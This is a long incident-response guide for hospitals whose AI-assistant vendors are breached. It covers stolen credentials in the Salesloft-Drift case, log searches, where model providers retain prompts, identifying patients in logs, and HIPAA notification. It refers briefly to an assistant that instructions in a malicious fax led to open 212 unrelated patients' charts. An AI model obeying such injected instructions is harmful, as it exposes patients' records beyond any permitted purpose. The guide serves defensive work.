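If an intruder can still read the vendor's key store, they can steal the replacement credential too. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to disconnect Drift from Salesforce and reconnect it. A week later, it recommended that customers with ordinary API keys revoke them and reconnect with new ones. Mandiant's final summary put the intrusion between 22 March and 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Customers who followed the early advice may therefore have given new credentials to a system the intruder could still access.

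Salesloft had seen no sign of continuing malicious activity when it gave that advice, so a vendor's statement that it sees none isn't enough. Before the example hospital issues a new EHR credential, it should ask the vendor how the thief got in, how that route was closed and where the new secret will be stored. If the vendor doesn't yet know how the thief got in, the hospital should wait.

The new credential should also have fewer permissions. The EHR could accept it only from the vendor's listed IP addresses and limit each lookup to a patient whom staff have confirmed. *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach*, a blog post by the security company Xcitium, reports that the Drift campaign targeted the login company Okta, but the stolen token failed because it came from an unrecognised address. An address restriction wouldn't stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's own servers.

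### When is a short delay defensible?

Preserving evidence is seldom a good reason to leave a stolen credential active. Revoking it doesn't normally delete the logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from logs even though the thief had deleted the export job. The list of live sessions may disappear when the EHR team ends them, but exporting it first is reasonable if that takes a couple of minutes. Leaving the credential active for hours to watch what the thief does next would expose more patients.

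Patient safety can justify a longer delay before suspending the account. The example hospital's fax assistant is unlikely to need one, because staff can read the letters themselves. But if another hospital used the same account to send urgent potassium results to ward staff at night, suspending it without warning could leave a dangerous result unread. That hospital might take 30 minutes to set up phone calls from the laboratory, and limit what the credential can access in the meantime.

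A limit on reads per minute makes such a delay much safer. A read is one request to the EHR for a piece of a chart, such as a list of results. If the assistant normally makes 4,000 reads over a ten-hour day, it averages 6.7 a minute. With a cap of 10 a minute, a 30-minute delay allows at most 300 reads, including the legitimate ones. Without a cap, a thief who can make 50 reads a second could make 90,000 in that time.

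The hospital should also restrict the account to the vendor's known network addresses during the delay. The incident commander and the clinical safety lead should record the reason for the delay and a fixed end time, so that it doesn't continue overnight.

### How to search for the thief

The audit analyst first compares the source addresses in the EHR access log with the vendor's list. Salesloft told companies whose software connects to Drift to make this comparison and to suspect any successful connection that used a Drift token from an unlisted address.

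Searching only for addresses that look suspicious would be less reliable. Of the 20 malicious addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Cloudflare recorded only the other two, one at Amazon's cloud service and one at DigitalOcean, another cloud company. If the assistant vendor also uses Amazon's cloud, a thief's address there could look ordinary to an analyst who doesn't have the exact list.

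The time of day can also help, since reads at 3 a.m. are hard to explain if no nurse was using the assistant and the vendor had no overnight jobs scheduled. The analyst should also check the name each connecting program gives. Several of the Drift connections came from general-purpose Python scripts, and one program used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A careful thief could copy the name of the vendor's software, so a familiar name doesn't prove that a connection is legitimate.

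None of these checks would detect a thief who used the hospital's own key to the vendor, because the vendor's software would carry out the lookups from its usual address. The analyst would have to compare the vendor's logs with the hospital's record of the requests it sent. Any request that appears only in the vendor's logs is suspect.

### A worked example: 128,000 reads in 11 days

Suppose the thief took the EHR credential, and the vendor believes this happened 11 days before it called the hospital. About as much time passed between the first malicious login at Cloudflare and the notice. All the figures below are invented.

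The assistant normally makes 4,000 reads a day, so the analyst would expect 44,000 over 11 days. The EHR access log contains 128,000, an excess of 84,000.

| Days | Reads in the log | Expected reads | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20,600 | 20,000 | 600 |
| 6–8 | 93,000 | 12,000 | 81,000 |
| 9–11 | 14,400 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 128,000 | 44,000 | 84,000 |

The excess is only an estimate of the thief's activity. If daily reads normally range from 3,600 to 4,400, the expected total is between 39,600 and 48,400, and the excess could be between 79,600 and 88,400.

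The thief might also have made the 600 extra reads in the first five days, so investigating only days 6 to 8 could miss part of the theft. An alarm based on volume would miss these reads because they amount to 120 a day, well within ordinary variation. At about 13 reads per chart, they could cover about 46 patients. The Cloudflare thief took some case data on 13 August, four days before the main export.

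The privacy officer needs the names of the affected patients, which the figure of 84,000 doesn't provide. Suppose the 128,000 reads cover 9,300 patients. The thief opened the charts of 6,400 of them, and the assistant opened 3,100 in its normal work, with 200 patients in both groups. The analyst doesn't know this split at first because the log lists all 128,000 reads under one account name, and subtracting the expected number of reads doesn't show which ones were the thief's.

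If 84,000 of the reads came from an unlisted address, the hospital can probably count the 6,400 patients whose records were read. The number of reads from that address should be close to the number of reads above normal. If only 61,000 came from that address, the other 23,000 would still need an explanation, and the thief might have had a second way in.

Separating the thief's reads from the vendor's is harder if the thief worked from inside the vendor's servers, because every read would come from a listed address. The analyst can then match the reads to tool calls in the inference log, as in the prompt injection investigation, and count the patients whose records were read without a matching tool call. This works only if the inference log is complete and the intruder couldn't edit it.

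If neither method works, the hospital may have to count all 9,300 patients as affected. It would know that the assistant opened many of their charts for legitimate reasons, but it couldn't show which ones. The count would then include 2,900 people whose charts the thief never opened.

The 11-day window depends on the vendor's evidence of when the thief obtained the key. In the Salesloft breach, the intruders first got in about four and a half months before the August exports. If the example vendor can't show when the key was stolen, the window should start at the earliest possible date. The baseline of 4,000 may then be wrong too, because it would include the activity of a thief who had been reading a few hundred items a day for months. Counting the tool calls in the inference log gives a better baseline, provided the thief didn't create them.

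### Further credentials

A thief can use a stolen credential to find others by reading text that contains keys or passwords. Cloudflare searched support cases that a thief had copied and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could have pasted in while asking for help. It found no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all.

TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reports the criminal group's claim that it used secrets from the Drift theft to breach Gainsight, another software company, and then 285 more Salesforce accounts. The group has an interest in exaggerating the figure, but this sequence of breaches is plausible given what Cloudflare found in its own support cases.

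At the example hospital, the security analyst should check for exposed credentials in support tickets, shared setup documents and any messages that the thief could have read. Larsen and colleagues recommend automated tools that detect typical key patterns, and searches for words such as "password" and "secret". The vendor has to search its own code and settings. If a technician pasted the EHR credential into a support ticket, a theft from the ticket system would expose it, even if the vendor's first report mentioned only the ticket system's own key.

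The analyst should replace an exposed key without waiting for proof that someone has used it. The hospital also has to search the logs for each exposed key, because replacing a key doesn't show whether a thief has already used it. An inventory of the assistant's accounts and keys makes this work much quicker.

### How well does the Drift case fit an AI assistant?

The Drift tokens gave access mainly to sales records, support cases and email. No account of the theft describes anyone using a vendor's credential to read an EHR. Still, the same weakness exists wherever a vendor stores its customers' credentials together, and an EHR account with access to every patient would be far more valuable than a list of sales contacts.

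Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) reports that the thieves who breached Salesloft took valid tokens for hundreds of services, including OpenAI. The notices from Google and Salesloft describe thefts from Salesforce and email but no use of the OpenAI tokens. The case shows that thieves can collect model keys in bulk, but it doesn't show what they do with them.

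It also provides only partial evidence on speed. Mandiant's published summary doesn't include when the tokens left Drift's cloud environment, so the delay before their first use is unknown. At Cloudflare, more than four days passed between the first login and the main export, so an alert about an unlisted address could have prevented that export. Once the export began, it finished too quickly for anyone to realistically respond.

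The danger to healthcare organisations continued into 2026. RH-ISAC, the threat-sharing organisation for retail and hospitality, summarises research that Microsoft published in July 2026 in *ShinyHunters Abusing OAuth to Compromise SaaS Apps*. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, ShinyHunters got into customers' cloud services through deceptive phone calls, compromised suppliers and badly configured guest access. The group abused OAuth connections to steal data and keep its access.

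The HIPAA Journal's *Health-ISAC Warns of Increasing ShinyHunters Healthcare Data Theft Attacks* lists recent victims, including the device makers Medtronic and iRhythm and the primary care company One Medical. It doesn't attribute any of these attacks to a stolen vendor key, and ShinyHunters typically starts by phoning staff to get a password or login device reset. But the group also has a record of getting in through suppliers. Bleeping Computer's *Health-ISAC warns of rising ShinyHunters data theft attacks on healthcare* describes numerous attacks on integration companies over two years, which gave the group OAuth tokens for services such as Salesforce and Snowflake, a data storage company.

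The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025) gave organisations technical signs of the Drift method to search for in their logs, and the American Hospital Association passed the warning on to hospitals. It came on 12 September, almost four weeks after the thief had finished copying Cloudflare's support cases.

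## What should a hospital do when a breached vendor held patient data in its model logs?

Suppose the assistant vendor calls the example hospital to report that an intruder has copied records from the logging company. Most of the response is working out what the logs contained and which patients appear in them, because revoking keys or switching off the assistant won't recover the data.

Vendors are involved in a growing share of large health data breaches. According to a HIPAA Journal analysis cited in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026), business associates were involved in 43% of large breaches reported to US regulators in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 20% between 2009 and 2017. These figures cover all kinds of vendors, including billing companies, so they don't show how often AI logs were involved.

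### Where can a prompt persist?

The logging company may not have the only copy. After the vendor's software processes a fax, the text can remain in any of these places:

| Place | Why the copy exists | How long it usually lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application trace (the software's step-by-step record) | Engineers use it to find faults | Whatever the vendor sets | Vendor |
| Gateway (a relay between the vendor and the model provider) | Tracks cost and limits use | From no storage to indefinite | Vendor or gateway company |
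| Model provider's abuse monitoring | Detects misuse of the model | Often up to 30 days, longer if flagged | Model provider |
| Saved conversation at the model provider | Lets the software continue an earlier exchange | From 30 days to indefinite | Vendor, through its settings |
| Logging company | Lets staff search and audit sessions | Whatever the vendor sets or pays for | Vendor and logging company |
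| Cache | Saves reprocessing repeated text | Often up to 24 hours | Model provider |
| Search index | Finds passages in past documents | Until someone removes the document | Vendor |
| Test set | Checks new versions against real cases | Until someone deletes it | Vendor's engineers |
| Backup | Restores a system after a failure | Often longer than the original | Whoever runs the system |

The assistant vendor's own copies are easy to overlook because the model provider's retention terms don't cover them. For example, a setup template from AWS sends records of model requests to two storage services in the vendor's account. On Google's cloud, the vendor can have requests and responses written to a database table, although this is off by default. In both cases, the vendor's settings determine how long the text stays there.

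The same applies to traces that the vendor sends to a logging company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that once a trace reaches the service the customer chose, that service's retention and access rules apply. Customers with Anthropic's HIPAA setup can export only metadata from Anthropic's side, but the vendor's software can still send full prompts directly to the logging company.

A copy can also remain after the original is deleted. If the logging company deletes sessions after 30 days but keeps monthly backups for a year, a fax from January may still be in a backup in December. An engineer may also have saved 200 badly scanned letters as test cases and forgotten about them.

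### What do model providers keep?

A vendor may tell the hospital that it has "zero data retention", meaning that the model provider agrees not to store prompts or outputs after it returns an answer. This agreement doesn't cover logs kept by the vendor or the logging company, and it has exceptions even at the provider.

The table summarises current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*), AWS (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*) and Microsoft. Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting models from several companies.

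| Provider | What it may keep | What can remain after the customer opts out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; saved responses for at least 30 days by default in one main service | Threads, files and search indexes until the customer deletes them; images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs for 30 days with its newest models | Flagged sessions for up to two years; uploaded files until deletion or expiry |
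| Google Cloud | Abuse logs, with no period given; caches for up to 24 hours, some of them on disk | Text sent to its Search feature for up to 3 days, or to its Maps feature for 30 |
| AWS (Bedrock) | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, for up to 30 days | Safety copies for some models, if the customer has changed only the setting for saved responses |
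| Microsoft | Samples of suspicious prompts for human review, with no period given | Saved conversation histories until the customer deletes them |

A provider may still store patient data under a BAA. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) requires customers who use its API with PHI to have either zero data retention or a less strict setting that keeps content out of the abuse logs. But the services OpenAI allows for PHI include threads and search indexes, which hold text until someone deletes it. A vendor could follow these rules and still have two years of faxes in saved threads.

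Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30-day retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, this applies to vendors that use the models with PHI through the company's HIPAA-ready interface. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another option for eligible customers, who can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems check it for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system.

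These arrangements reduce what a thief could take from the model provider. But if the customer is the assistant vendor, they create another store of prompts in the vendor's cloud account, which responders also need to check if the vendor is breached.

The vendor should supply the terms that applied when the sessions took place, as well as the current ones, because the terms change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a customer using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send its prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. According to AWS's current page, Amazon stores the retained text itself and doesn't share it with model providers. For a session from June, the hospital would have to ask about Anthropic too.

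### Has a model learned the data?

Patients and board members may ask whether the AI model now contains the stolen information. Storing a prompt in a log doesn't change the model, but training on it adjusts the model's weights, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training text.

Hospital staff can search a log, count the patients in it and delete it. If a model has learned patients' details, staff can't list the patients affected, and deleting the training file doesn't remove those details from the model. The usual remedy is to withdraw the model and train a replacement without the data.

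OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all state that they don't train their models on business customers' prompts without permission. The assistant vendor, however, may have used real faxes to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists leakage of training data among the AI risks that vendors leave unreported, so the hospital has to ask about it directly. If the vendor did fine-tune a model, responders also need to know whether the intruder could copy the training files or use the model.

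### What should the hospital ask on the first day?

The vendor liaison can send these questions while the vendor is still investigating. "We don't know yet" is an acceptable answer on the first day if the vendor also says when it will give the next update.

| Question | Proof to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which stores could the intruder read, and on which dates? | Each store's access records, including downloads and their size |
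| What does one stored record contain? | A complete record of a test session about an invented patient |
| How far back do the records go? | The date of the oldest record and the history of the retention setting |
| Where are the other copies? | The list of nine places above, each marked yes, no or unknown |
| Has automatic deletion stopped? | Written confirmation, with the time it stopped |
| How many of the hospital's sessions were stored? | A count for each day |
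| What did the model provider keep? | The contract terms and account settings from the dates of the sessions |
| Has anyone trained a model on the hospital's text? | A signed answer that covers the vendor and its subcontractors |

The hospital can check a vendor's retention claim most quickly by looking at the date of the oldest record. If the vendor says it keeps logs for 30 days and the oldest record is five months old, either the setting failed or someone made an exception. The hospital can also compare the number of sessions stored each day with its own record of requests sent to the vendor. If it sent 317 requests on a day with only 240 stored sessions, the difference needs an explanation.

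Some account settings also provide direct evidence of whether data is being stored. On Microsoft's service, "ContentLogging: false" appears only when storage for abuse monitoring is off. But this value doesn't cover saved conversation histories, and a screenshot taken today doesn't prove what the setting was last month.

A vendor's statement that it has seen no evidence of misuse doesn't mean that nobody copied the data. The hospital should assume that the intruder copied everything within reach unless complete access records show otherwise. Network records can sometimes limit the estimate of how much was taken. Suppose the stored sessions come to 28 gigabytes, or about 3 gigabytes when compressed. If only 200 megabytes left the logging company during the intrusion, the intruder can't have taken more than about 7% of the text. The hospital would still need file-level records to know which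 sessions were copied.

### How can staff get the log without creating another leak?

The hospital needs part of the log to identify patients, but every export creates another copy of the PHI. The privacy officer should first ask for a table of each session's identifier, time and user, along with any patient numbers in the tool calls. Staff can then request the full text in batches for the text search. They don't need the vendor's standing instructions, which repeat in every session.

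A breached vendor's email and file-sharing systems may not be safe for sending exported logs. The hospital can instead create its own encrypted storage folder and give the vendor a temporary credential that can add files but not read or delete them. The vendor calculates a hash of each file and reads it out over the phone, and the hospital checks it against the uploaded file. Staff also compare the number of sessions in the export with the daily session counts.

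Nobody should paste sample prompts into a support ticket. OpenAI's HIPAA guide forbids PHI in support requests, and under Anthropic's BAA, PHI shouldn't appear in support tickets either. Attackers can also target support systems, as the Cloudflare case showed. The provider's staff can usually find a request from a session identifier and a time.

The model provider may be unable to fill gaps in the vendor's log. According to AWS, some models on Bedrock keep a copy for safety review even when the customer asks the service not to store the response, and the customer can't retrieve that copy. The vendor therefore couldn't use it to find affected patients.

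### How do staff identify patients in free text?

Tool calls are the easiest place to start identifying patients because they contain patient numbers. But each number identifies only the person whose chart the assistant opened, and the prompt may name others, such as a newborn's mother, a kidney donor or a patient whose page got into the wrong fax. Staff should search the text of every session, even those with a patient number.

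The search compares the text with the hospital's master patient list. Names alone produce too many false matches, since a hospital with 400,000 patients may have dozens called Maria Garcia. A name with a date of birth is usually enough, and a phone number or address can settle most of the remaining cases. The search should allow for a few misread characters in faxes.

Staff also have to search for identifiers that mean little to an outsider. In June 2026, employees at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology data into AI tools, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026). The data contained no names or contact details, but it included medical record numbers, examination numbers and the dates and times of scans. A search for names would have missed these patients, although the hospital could look up each of them by record number.

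Reviewers then read the sessions in which the program found no patients. They should also read a random sample of the other sessions to estimate how often the program misses a patient. If they read 300 random sessions and find no missed patients, up to about 1% of all sessions could still contain one, by the same formula used to calculate the limits for clean test runs.

Some sessions will remain unmatched, for several reasons:

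- **The text is unreadable or incomplete.** Staff can look for the original in the fax queue, using the time of the session.
- **The text fits several patients.** The EHR access log may show which chart a nurse opened a minute later.
- **The person isn't a patient of the hospital.** The clinic that sent the letter may be able to identify them.
- **The text has clinical details but no identifiers.** A second reviewer decides whether a rare diagnosis, a date or a place could still identify the person.

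Staff should list any sessions that remain unresolved after these checks, with the reason and the reviewer's name for each. The privacy officer needs this list to decide whom to notify. Every report to the board should show the number of unresolved sessions next to the patient count, and staff shouldn't drop these sessions to make the count look final.

If the model log has expired or the intruder deleted it, the hospital can build a substitute from the EHR access log, which shows every chart that the assistant's account opened. This misses people whose faxes the assistant summarised without opening their charts, so staff have to add them from the original faxes and portal messages.

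### The example hospital: 9,500 sessions or 57,000?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the hospital has about 317 sessions a day, as in the prompt injection example, but the logging company keeps them for 30 days instead of seven. The thief copied every stored session in one night.

The vendor first reports that 30 days of logs were exposed, covering 9,500 sessions and 6,200 patients. On the third day, the hospital asks for the date of the oldest record and learns that it is almost six months old. An engineer investigating a fault had set up a second copy of the logs in the same account, with a retention period of 180 days, and nobody had turned it off.

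| | Stated retention | With the debugging copy |
|---|---|---|
| Days of sessions | 30 | 180 |
| Sessions | 9,500 | 57,000 |
| Patients | 6,200 | 24,000 |

The number of sessions is six times as large, but the number of patients is only about four times as large because many patients appear in more than one session. A hospital that accepted the first answer would have missed 17,800 people, or 74% of those affected. Multiplying the first patient count by six would have given 37,200, which is too high.

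Patient numbers in the tool calls identify at least one person in 49,000 of the 57,000 sessions. The text search finds someone in another 6,800, and adds relatives and other people to sessions that already had a match. People read the remaining 1,200 sessions, which takes 80 hours at four minutes each, compared with 3,800 hours to read all 57,000. They resolve 1,050, and the privacy officer reports 24,000 patients and 150 unresolved sessions.

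The total would be higher if the thief had stayed longer. A thief who can read a 30-day log for ten days sees the 30 days already stored and ten days of new sessions. That exposes 40 days of sessions, or about 12,700, even if the log never holds more than 9,500 at once.

### Should the vendor delete the data or preserve it?

A hospital should not tell the vendor to delete the stored text right after a breach, because that text is the best evidence of whose data the thief took. Without it, the hospital may have to notify far more people than necessary, or may miss some of them. Lawyers, regulators and insurers may also need it later.

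Keeping everything also puts more patient data at risk. With a 30-day log, automatic deletion removes about 317 sessions of evidence each day until the vendor stops it. The log then grows by 317 sessions a day, in a store that an intruder has already accessed. After 90 days without deletion, it would contain 38,000 sessions instead of 9,500.

The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by separating the evidence from the working log:

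1. The vendor stops automatic deletion in every affected store.
2. A forensic team makes an encrypted copy, records its hash and keeps it offline.
3. The hospital checks that it can open the copy and that the daily counts match.
4. The hospital's lawyer agrees in writing that the vendor can delete the original records.
5. The vendor deletes them and turns automatic deletion back on, ideally with a shorter period.
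6. The privacy officer limits access to the evidence copy and sets a date to review whether the hospital still needs it.

The hospital should also ask for proof of deletion. A deletion certificate is weak evidence by itself, so staff can choose ten known sessions and have the vendor search for them in each data store, including the search index and test sets. Some copies will take longer to delete. OpenAI removes certain saved threads from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them, so a certificate dated the same day would be premature. For backups, the vendor may only be able to give an expiry date.

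A court can override all of these periods. In May 2025, in the copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary business use of its API. OpenAI said it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. In October 2025, the court ended the general duty, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

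For several months, a vendor could have promised in good faith that OpenAI would delete prompts after 30 days, and been wrong. OpenAI's current terms apply the 30-day limit "unless longer retention is required by law". A hospital working out when its data was exposed should ask whether any legal hold applied to the provider, the vendor or the logging company during that period. Zero data retention is still useful despite its exceptions, because a provider under a legal hold can't preserve text it never stored.

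### Did recent cases expose inference logs?

The recent cases resemble this scenario in different ways, but none of them is a confirmed theft of a hospital's inference logs.

| Case | What happened | Were inference logs exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Xsolis, January 2026 | An intruder took files from an AI vendor | Not mentioned |
| Johns Hopkins, reported October 2026 | A worker uploaded a spreadsheet about 3,182 patients to an unapproved AI tool | No theft of logs reported; the AI company received the data |
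| Washington State care facilities, reported November 2026 | Staff used ChatGPT to draft case summaries | No theft of logs reported; the AI company received the data |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Security researchers entered its business systems | No, according to Anthropic |

The closest match is the breach at Xsolis, a business associate that sells AI software to help hospitals and insurers review whether patients need hospital care. teiss' *Healthcare AI firm Xsolis discloses breach affecting nearly 1.4 million patients* reports that a phishing attack gave an intruder access from 20 to 22 January 2026 and that the breach affected 1,396,519 people. The company's notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *Xsolis Data Breach Impacts 1.4 Million People*, describes the stolen material as "certain files". Those files could have included prompts or model outputs, or they could have been ordinary documents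 that clients had sent, so a hospital that used Xsolis would have to ask the company what they contained.

Xsolis (2026) discovered the intrusion on 22 January and issued its public statement on 5 June, 134 days later. Xsolis' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a June letter to patients, says the company had "recently informed" their healthcare provider. If a hospital learns of a breach that late, logs from the time of the intrusion that were kept for only 30 days will be gone unless the vendor put a hold on them when it discovered the breach. The vendor therefore has to preserve the evidence on the day of discovery, even if it hasn't told its customers yet.

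In the Johns Hopkins case, which involved no attacker, the spreadsheet an employee uploaded at the Bayview hospital contained names, record numbers, treatment dates and medications, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, conversation and file, and asked the AI company to delete the data as well.

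In such a case, the privacy officer should export the conversations before the employee deletes anything or closes the account, because they may be the only record of which patients were mentioned. Johns Hopkins had a spreadsheet, which makes patients easy to count, but counting is harder when someone has typed details into a chat over several weeks. In Washington State, an employee of the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medications. The state notified 12 patients' families, and a similar incident at Western State Hospital affected four patients. 葉 reports that both facilities told staff to delete the uploaded content before closing their accounts. That order is right, since a person who closes the account first may no longer be able to see what it contained.

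The security startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Based on that statement, a hospital whose vendor used Anthropic's models would have had no affected patients to identify. It could still have warned the vendor about phishing, because a thief with account details can write a convincing message asking for a new key.

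AI transcripts have also reached the wrong people without anyone breaking in. After an incident like the one with the Ontario meeting assistant, the hospital has to trace both the transcript held by the AI company and the copies in recipients' mailboxes, neither of which appears in its EHR access log.

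## Who must be notified, and by when?

The example hospital has counted 212 patients in the malicious fax incident, 6,400 in the theft of the EHR credential and 24,000 in the theft of the model logs. HIPAA requires it to write to the patients in each incident that was a breach. Whether an incident was a breach is hardest to decide when only software read the records.

### How does HIPAA define a breach?

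The breach rule is 45 CFR 164.400 to 164.414, which appears in the government's online edition of federal regulations as *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. A privacy officer can apply it as four questions:

1. Did someone acquire, access, use or disclose PHI in a way that HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not permit?
2. Was the PHI unsecured, meaning that an unauthorised person could read it?
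3. Does one of three exceptions apply?
4. If not, can the hospital show a low probability that the incident compromised the PHI?

The first exception covers unintentional access by a workforce member, or by someone else acting under the hospital's or a business associate's authority, if the person acted in good faith and within the scope of that authority. The second covers an accidental disclosure between two authorised people at the same organisation. Neither exception applies if someone then uses or discloses the data improperly. The third applies when the hospital believes in good faith that an unauthorised recipient could not have kept the information, as when a nurse hands papers to the wrong patient and takes them straight back.

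Under HIPAA, a hospital must presume a breach unless a risk assessment shows otherwise. The assessment must consider at least four factors: the kind of data and how easily it identifies someone, who used or received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital has the burden of proof, so it needs to keep a written assessment. Alternatively, it can skip the assessment and notify everyone.

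Encryption matters at the second question. HHS treats suitably encrypted PHI as secure, provided the thief doesn't also have the decryption key. If an intruder copies an encrypted backup of the model logs and nothing else, the hospital has no notices to send. But disk encryption doesn't help if the intruder signs in to the logging company's search page or opens charts with a stolen EHR credential, because those systems decrypt the text for display.

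### Does a lookup count if nobody saw the result?

For 181 of the 212 patients, the assistant opened the chart but wrote nothing about it. The hospital has no evidence that any person read these charts.

The wording of the rule suggests that such a lookup can still be a breach. The definition lists "access" and "use" separately from "disclosure" and doesn't require a person to read anything. Whether someone viewed the data is one factor in the later risk assessment, and including that factor would make little sense if a breach always required viewing. In its 2016 ransomware guidance, HHS similarly presumes a breach when malware encrypts patient data, even if no attacker has read it.

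The Privacy Rule does not seem to permit opening a stranger's chart because of instructions in a malicious letter, even though the vendor's account had technical permission to open every chart. The rule allows access for particular purposes, such as treatment, payment and running the hospital, and this access serves none of them. However, HHS does not appear to have ruled on a case involving an AI assistant.

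The answer may be different when an assistant opens the right patient's chart but retrieves more than it needs. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard generally requires a hospital to limit PHI to what a purpose requires. Lee and colleagues point out that the standard exempts treatment, and that hospitals apply it by giving each job role a level of access instead of reviewing every request. They therefore consider testing whether each lookup was necessary to be stricter than the law requires, though a hospital may choose to impose that test on AI agents.

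The exemption covers only disclosures to a healthcare provider, and requests by one, for treatment. When a hospital's own staff use records internally, the limits for their job role still apply. No regulator appears to have said what role an AI assistant has. If the assistant retrieves a patient's passport number while summarising that patient's kidney results, the hospital has a good argument that no breach occurred, as long as its policies gave the assistant that access.

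The exemption doesn't help with the injected fax, because it relaxes a limit on the amount of data but doesn't make the purpose a permitted one. Opening three charts to find the right J. Rivera is easier to defend, since staff have to match a referral to a patient before treatment.

### Can the good-faith exception cover software?

The nurse asked for an ordinary summary, and nobody at the hospital meant to open a stranger's chart. The first exception covers unintentional access by a "workforce member or person", but an AI assistant is neither under HIPAA's general definitions. Those definitions describe a workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under an organisation's direct control, and a person as a human being, a company or another legal entity.

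A hospital's lawyer could instead argue that the nurse or the vendor opened the chart, using the assistant as a tool. The vendor is a company, so it fits the definition of a person. Two problems remain:

- **The statute has narrower wording.** Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of HHS commentary, traces the exception to the HITECH Act, a 2009 law. The Act refers to an "employee or individual", which fits a nurse much better than a company.
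- **The access has to be within the scope of authority.** The nurse had authority to ask about one patient. The vendor had authority to carry out lookups for the hospital's requests, and the letter's request wasn't one of them.

The argument based on the nurse is stronger, especially if the assistant uses the nurse's own login. But it is untested, and a hospital that relies on it could be out of compliance if the analogy is rejected. The other exceptions fit no better. The third, for example, requires that the recipient couldn't have kept the data, but the logging company's records contain every chart the assistant opened.

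### The risk assessment for the 181 patients

The hospital has a more promising argument in the four factors.

| Factor | In favour of low risk | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | None | Names, dates of birth and test results |
| Who used or received it | Only companies bound by HIPAA contracts | A stranger caused the access deliberately |
| Acquired or viewed | No person is known to have read it | Software processed and stored it |
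| Risk reduced | The vendor restricted access to the logs and will delete the extra copies | Deletion may take months |

In its 2013 commentary on the rule, HHS said that an owner who recovers a stolen laptop could find a low probability of compromise if a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files. The fax incident is less clear, because the assistant opened the charts. But if complete network records show that nothing left the vendor's systems, the privacy officer could reasonably reach the same conclusion for these 181 patients. If the vendor can't produce those records, the hospital can't meet its burden of proof and should notify the patients.

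Nurses may have seen the other 31 patients' details in summaries. The second exception might cover that, but an AI assistant made the disclosure, not an authorised person. Notifying all 212 patients is the safer choice because the letters cost little and the law is unsettled, although some patients will worry about an incident in which nobody read their records.

The choice matters more in a bigger incident. If an assistant opened 600 charts and mentioned 90 of the patients, the hospital would have to report to HHS within 60 days if it counted the other 510 patients as affected. Otherwise, it could wait until after the end of the year.

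### The stolen key and the copied logs

These incidents raise fewer legal questions, because a thief had access to the data.

A stolen key doesn't always mean a breach of PHI. No patient data was involved if the thief took the vendor's model key and only ran unrelated prompts. A thief who took the EHR credential could have opened charts, but didn't if complete logs record no use of it. In both cases the vendor may still have to tell the hospital, because HIPAA requires business associates to report security incidents as well as breaches.

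In the earlier example, the thief opened 6,400 charts, so a finding of low risk would be very hard to defend. HIPAA also requires notice to people whose data the hospital "reasonably" believes the thief accessed. If staff can't separate the thief's lookups from the assistant's, the hospital might have to notify all 9,300 patients in the log.

The log theft is a breach affecting 24,000 people, unless the copies were properly encrypted. The duty to notify also covers people who never became patients of the hospital, such as someone who was referred but never came for an appointment. It is less clear whether a relative named in someone else's chart must receive a letter. That depends partly on whether the text contains health information about the relative, such as a mother's test results in her newborn's referral.

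### Who gets a notice?

| Who must notify | Who receives the notice | When the duty applies | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associate | Hospital | Any breach of unsecured PHI | 60 calendar days after discovery |
| Hospital | Each affected person | Any breach of unsecured PHI | 60 calendar days after discovery |
| Hospital | HHS | 500 or more people | At the same time as the patient notices |
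| Hospital | HHS | Fewer than 500 people | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |
| Hospital | Prominent news outlets | More than 500 residents of one state | 60 calendar days after discovery |

Notice to patients, the media and the hospital must go out "without unreasonable delay" and within 60 days at the latest. A hospital that has every name and address on day 12 therefore shouldn't wait until day 60.

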